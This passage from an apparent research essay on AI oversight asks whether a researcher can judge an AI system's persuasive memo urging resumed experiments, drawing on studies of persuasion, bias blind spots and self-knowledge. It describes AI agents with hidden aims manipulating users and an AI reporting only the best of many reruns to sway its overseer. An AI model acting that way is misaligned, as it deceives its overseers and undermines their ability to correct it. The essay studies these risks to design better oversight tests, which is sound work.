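The reviewers studied by Liu, Jecmen and colleagues readily changed their scores, while the forecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The two groups differed in many ways, but one likely reason they responded differently is that a graph can settle a question about a result, whereas nothing available in 2022 could settle a question about 2100. A research memo usually contains claims of both kinds.

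| What the memo claims | What the researcher can do | What she still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions for the larger models were badly chosen | Read the questions and compare them with the earlier ones | Whether the difference is big enough to matter |
| Better questions would restore the effect | Order a short rerun with questions she chose in advance | Whether one rerun is enough |
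| The experiments should resume | Nothing that gives an answer before the experiments are done | Whether this is the best use of the computing time |

The first two rows resemble what Bowkis and colleagues call "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria and reliable agreement among experts. Their standard example is proving a theorem. If a computer can check each step of a proof, it doesn't matter how persuasive the author is. The last row is a "fuzzy" task, which has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as identifying whether a picture shows a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as steering research or deciding what a result implies.

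Bowkis and colleagues draw mostly on historical evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research on making advanced AI safe can't rely on later work to expose its errors, because the decisive test would be to release a system and see whether it does harm. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike those that human reviewers have learned to look for.

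Studies of peer review give this argument some support. A preliminary study from the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, found that reviewers at the *BMJ* dealt well with errors in how a study was done but were much less aware of flaws in the theory behind it. The first finding is hard to reconcile with Schroter and colleagues' counts, but the contrast fits Bowkis and colleagues' distinction. Reviewers can look for a missing control group, but a mistaken assumption that their whole field shares does not look like an error to them.

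AI systems may have a similar weakness. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI revise rejected papers in response to reviews. An AI reviewer judged that the revisions resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. An AI that revises its memo before sending it could likewise fix almost everything the researcher knows how to check and still be arguing for an experiment that isn't worth running.

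Bowkis and colleagues' argument is open to several objections. Famous mistakes such as the aether show that experts can be wrong together, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would also require the cases in which scientists judged a research direction correctly, which historians have less reason to write about.

Much of the evidence on research judgments also shows inconsistency, which is a different problem from systematic error. Bao and colleagues compared pairs of papers submitted to 46 conferences and found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In two NeurIPS tests cited by Kirgis and colleagues, separate committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. If errors are random, the researcher can reduce them by averaging several colleagues' answers. Averaging also weakens a bias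 that differs between people, such as each scientist's preference for ideas like their own. It doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as the forecasters' underestimates of AI progress.

An overseer with flawed judgment may still be hard to persuade. The same weakness could make her accept a bad argument for a promising-looking research direction or cling to a bad decision despite a good argument against it. Bowkis and colleagues show why her errors might go unnoticed, but which way she errs depends on what the AI argues for and how much she trusts it.

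The decision in the running case is easier to correct than the decisions that worry them most. If she wrongly resumes the experiments, she loses computing time and may find out within months. A wrong result is more dangerous when it becomes part of the evidence that a new AI system is safe, because other people may act on it before anyone discovers the mistake.

### What a rerun can settle

The researcher can often make part of a fuzzy question checkable by ordering a rerun. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp tasks contain many small choices. Here, someone has to decide which new test questions count as better.

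Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) explain in *Phantom Evidence* that those choices matter because trying many analyses makes a convincing result likely even if the claim is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose a rerun with a new set of questions would show a convincing effect 90% of the time if the method works and 2% if it doesn't. A single success then multiplies the odds that the method works by 45. But if the AI tried 20 independent sets and reported only the best, a method that doesn't work would still have a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one success. Even if a working method were certain to succeed, the reported result would multiply the odds by only about 3.

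The memo would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs to either check the logs for how many analyses the AI tried or choose the new questions herself before anyone runs them. Polishing the memo can't make up for a weak result, because it adds no information about the method beyond what is in the data.

The sixty references need similar care. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people tend to make mistakes when they combine evidence that rests on a shared assumption. If forty of the references use the same public test questions, a flaw in those questions undermines all forty, so she should count them as closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' trial had trouble with a handful of citations that only seemed supportive.

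Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring how often a convincing output appears when the claim is false. She could do a rough version of this by giving the same AI system several old projects that are known to have failed, withholding the outcomes, and asking for the best case for continuing each one. If those memos convince her colleagues as often as memos for projects that succeeded, she should ignore how convincing the new memo is and wait for the rerun. The test works only if the AI has no information about how the old projects ended, so her laboratory would need to use its unpublished failures.

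## Whether experts know how persuadable they are

The researcher in the running case can protect herself by ordering a rerun, reading the logs or showing the memo to colleagues. These checks take time, and she will probably skip them if she trusts herself to see through a bad argument. Suppose a wrong decision to restart would waste 40 days of work, and a two-day check would certainly reveal the mistake. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that the memo has misled her, she expects to lose only 0.8 days (0.02 × 40) by skipping the check, which is less than the two days it takes. If the real chance is 20%, the expected loss is 8 days, and she should check.

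Psychologists have often found that people underestimate how much messages influence them. Expertise doesn't reliably correct this, although nobody seems to have measured it in people who oversee AI systems.

### Comparing predictions with behaviour

To measure overconfidence in resistance, researchers need separate predictions for correct reversals (changing a wrong decision) and false reversals (abandoning a right one), because an overseer can predict the total accurately but misjudge how many of each she will make. Suppose an AI disputes 20 of her decisions, 10 right and 10 wrong. She expects to correct six of the wrong ones and abandon one of the right ones, but she corrects three and abandons four. She predicted seven reversals and made seven, so the overall gap between prediction and result is zero. But she abandoned 40% of her right decisions after predicting 10%, a gap of 30 percentage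 points.

Researchers can also ask people afterwards how much an argument changed their views, and compare their answers with the measured change. This is easier than predicting the change, because people don't have to imagine an argument they haven't read, but it tests memory as well as self-knowledge.

### Seeing influence on others but not on oneself

Much of the older research measured only whether people think a message influences others more than themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this tendency the third-person effect in 1983. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* (Moser, Paul and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed studies of advertising. For commercials, political ads and other messages that people don't like to be swayed by, participants rated the effect on others 0.83 standard deviations higher than the effect on themselves.

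For ads promoting good causes, the difference reversed, and people said the ads influenced them more than other people, by 0.47 standard deviations in seven results and by 0.16 in a larger set of 33. Moser and colleagues think that both patterns come from a wish to look good, since people admire those who are hard to fool and those who respond to a worthy appeal. Scientists also admire colleagues who change their minds when the evidence is good. If the same wish affects an overseer, she may overestimate how often she will change her mind correctly and underestimate how often she will change it wrongly.

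These ratings don't show which estimate is wrong, because people might overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. Douglas and Sutton introduced a method for telling the two apart in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (2004), and later applied it to conspiracy theories about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*. One group of students rated how far they and their classmates agreed with several statements about her death. Another group first read the conspiracy theories, then gave the same ratings and estimated what they and their classmates had thought before reading. This second group correctly judged how much their classmates' views had changed but underestimated the change in their own.

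The students remembered their earlier views as closer to their new ones than they actually were. The researcher is partly protected against this because her order to stop the experiments is on file with her reasons. But if she didn't write down how sure she was, she may finish the memo believing that she had doubts all along.

People also notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, which Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross called the bias blind spot in 2002. In one of their studies, people rated themselves as better than average on various traits, then read about the bias that leads people to do this. Most still insisted that their ratings were accurate. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by their actions but look inward for signs of bias in themselves, and an unconscious bias leaves no such signs. An overseer who asks herself whether the memo has swayed her will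 mostly find the memo's reasons, which will feel like her own.

Scientists show the same pattern. Those surveyed for *Biases in ecological research* estimated the risk of bias in their own studies as much lower than in other studies in their field. The difference was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. The survey didn't measure the actual bias in their studies, and senior scientists may have learned to avoid some biases. But if the respondents were typical of their field, their studies can't on average be much less biased than the field's.

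The size of the blind spot depends on how researchers ask about it. *Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) found the blind spot in two large studies, but in a third it faded when people made predictions about themselves and others at the same time. *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* reports three replications of a related experiment by Pronin and Matthew Kugler. The effects were much smaller than in the original, and weak or absent when the same person rated both herself and others. A laboratory could therefore ask the researcher how often such a memo would fool a colleague before asking how often it would fool her. Her two answers would probably be closer together, but both could still be too low.

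### Showing people that an ad has fooled them

In 2002, Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether correcting people's belief that they are immune to deception helps them resist it. They taught students to distinguish ads that quoted a real authority from ads that used a fake one, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. In the first of three experiments, this training made the deceptive ads less persuasive and the honest ones more persuasive, so it improved students' discernment as well as their resistance.

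The third experiment compared two ways of giving the lesson. Some students heard only that ads like these can fool anyone. Others first rated a deceptive ad, and the experimenters then pointed out that the ad had fooled them if they had found it convincing and missed the fake expert. Only the students who had seen their own mistake resisted deceptive ads clearly better than untrained students did.

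Recent experiments suggest that general warnings about AI can work without such a demonstration. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies with 3,208 people, some of whom read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt the models to manipulate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.83 points on average. It also led people to argue back more and made them more aware of the attempt to persuade them.

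These results are compatible with those of Sagarin and colleagues, because the AI warnings gave people a reason to suspect the source, while the lesson that failed in 2002 was meant to make people doubt themselves. A researcher who knows that the memo is meant to persuade her has less to gain from another warning about the source, but she may still need evidence about her own mistakes. The AI experiments dealt with political opinions, so they can't show whether the warnings made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

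### What people notice about an AI's influence

There appears to be no published study in which professionals predicted how much an AI's argument would change their judgment and then encountered that argument. Several studies of the public come close to this design.

In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants how susceptible to persuasion they considered themselves. Across the three experiments combined, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in to the adviser, though the link was weak and inconsistent in the separate experiments. Self-rated resistance therefore predicted actual resistance, but only very weakly: if a typical person switched 70% of the time, someone who described herself as one standard deviation more resistant would still switch about 66% of the time. The questionnaire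 asked about general habits, and a question about the particular task might predict better.

People's opinion of an AI can also differ from their behaviour towards it. The same participants followed an adviser that they rated as unreliable. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested AI agents that had a hidden aim. In financial decisions, 86.8% of the people who used such an agent called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral agent. Only 13.2% mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. This rose to 28.9% when the agent also used known psychological tactics, so more manipulation was easier to notice. The researchers did not ask about motives, and more people might have voiced a suspicion if asked.

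Learning about the influence afterwards seems to undo only a little of it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help and could keep it or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. Where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Many may have kept the book because they liked it, but some may have thought the sales talk had worked only on other people.

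Self-reports still have some use. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people who read a strong warning about a model's political bias rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, and it did persuade them less. Reports like these may be good enough to compare two groups, even if everyone underestimates how much their own views changed.

Some influence is hard to report because it involves no argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and their opinions in a later survey shifted toward that side. If the researcher lets her AI system help draft the note that records her decision, the system could influence her in the same way, and her prediction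 of how she responds to arguments wouldn't cover this.

People can also misread what an AI is arguing for. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable difference between the position the AI took and the position participants thought it had taken. Someone who is wrong about the AI's position can't accurately report how far she moved toward it.

An overseer who correctly reports that her opinion has hardly changed may still act differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but its effects on behaviour had no visible relation to its effects on attitudes. Signing a petition takes much less thought than restarting a research project, but the result is still a reason to test what overseers decide as well as what they believe.

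### Expertise and the feeling of expertise

Experts might know their own limits better than laypeople do, because they have had more practice finding them. Research on "overclaiming", which means claiming to know things that don't exist, partly supports this idea.

In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people to rate their knowledge of finance and their familiarity with financial terms, including invented ones such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more familiarity with the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The same happened in other subjects, such as biology. Telling people that some of the terms were fictitious did not remove the link.

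That experiment was about people who felt like experts. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) later separated feeling like an expert from being one. People with more real knowledge claimed to know fewer things that didn't exist, whereas people who felt more expert claimed to know more of them. The protection from real knowledge was strongest among those who also considered themselves experts.

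This is good news for the researcher within her specialty. She knows how to detect dishonest answers, so she should notice when a method is unfamiliar. She is at greater risk in neighbouring subjects, where she feels competent but has less training. If the memo's case depends on the statistics of choosing test questions, she may accept a technical term that she should have looked up.

Professional philosophers provide a harder test, because they know some thought experiments extremely well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave them versions of two famous ones. The trolley problem asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The other asks people to choose between a safe and a risky programme against a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer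 the safe programme when it is described as saving 200 people, and the risky programme when the safe one is described as leaving 400 to die, though both descriptions of the safe programme mean the same thing.

The order of the trolley cases and the wording of the disease problem affected philosophers as much as other academics. Philosophers who claimed expertise in these questions, or who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, were no less affected. This comes close to showing that they overestimated their resistance to persuasion, since they thought their views were settled but a change of wording still moved them. But nobody asked them to predict the effect of the wording, so the study didn't measure the gap between the effect they expected and the actual effect.

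Making the philosophers wait and consider other ways of describing the case didn't help either. This is mild evidence against relying on a waiting period before acting on a memo, although a pause within a questionnaire is much shorter than a night's sleep.

Later research has mostly supported these findings. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that other experiments confirmed them. When the philosophers Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested five biases, expert ethicists showed some of them but did slightly better than laypeople in some cases. Order and wording are not arguments, and an expert may be better at resisting a bad argument than at ignoring a choice of words. But whoever writes a memo also chooses its order and wording, and the researcher's AI system could describe the same result as "a 40% loss of accuracy" or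 "60% of accuracy retained".

Ethicists rarely find out whether an answer was right, but experts who find out quickly can judge their own accuracy very well. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters make such predictions every day and see the result the next day. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they received ground-truth feedback.

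However, feedback improves only the judgment it concerns. A forecaster who learns whether it rained doesn't learn how easily a colleague can talk her out of a forecast. To become well calibrated about persuasion, the researcher would need to know which of her past reversals had been mistakes. General training doesn't replace that feedback, since planted errors still lowered the AI-trained physicians' scores.

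### Developers who misjudged AI's effect on their own work

A trial of software developers shows how far skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on their work, though it concerns productivity rather than persuasion. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, covered 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each one.

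| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

So a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. Doing the work had hardly changed their opinion that AI saved them time. A likely reason is that they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. An overseer has the same problem, because she never sees what she would have decided without the memo.

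The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) estimated that newer tools cut task times by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. These problems also make it impossible to say whether developers now judge the benefit more accurately.

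A reanalysis of the newer data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. People can therefore rank situations partly correctly and still misjudge the size of the effect. Similarly, an overseer might know that she is easier to persuade about statistics than about experimental design, but underestimate how persuadable she is on both.

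Knowing about the earlier error may also make people's estimates more modest. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the typical respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because its staff knew about the earlier trial, but they may also do different work or have overcorrected.

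### Measuring the gap in overseers

The experiments with students and consumers establish that people often underestimate how much messages influence them. The studies of philosophers and developers show that professionals can misjudge influences on their own thinking or work, even on familiar material. These results suggest that an overseer will underestimate how often an AI talks her out of a right decision, but this inference could be wrong. A researcher who reads constantly about deceptive AI may instead expect to be fooled more often than she is. She would then waste time on checks and turn down some good advice.

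Her laboratory could find out by also testing her with the AI's memos for old failed projects, provided she doesn't know how the projects ended. It could give her 20 memos on projects that it was right to stop, mixed with some on projects that it was right to continue, so that she can't succeed by refusing everything. Before reading any, she predicts how often she will give up a right decision. If she predicts 5% and gives up five of the 20, or 25%, her gap is 20 percentage points. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because someone with a true rate of 5% would give up five or more only about 3 times in 1,000.

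Predicting how persuadable she is might change how an overseer behaves, since someone who has just called herself hard to persuade may want to prove it. The laboratory could check this by asking only half of its overseers for a prediction. It should also use people rather than models as the readers, because Fan and colleagues suggest that a test in which one model tries to persuade another to hand over money may overestimate how easily people give in.

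Afterwards, the laboratory could show her the five memos that fooled her, much as Sagarin and colleagues showed students the ad that had fooled them. It would then need to repeat the test with new disputes of both kinds. If she gave up fewer right decisions but also corrected fewer wrong ones, the lesson would have made her more stubborn without making her a better judge.
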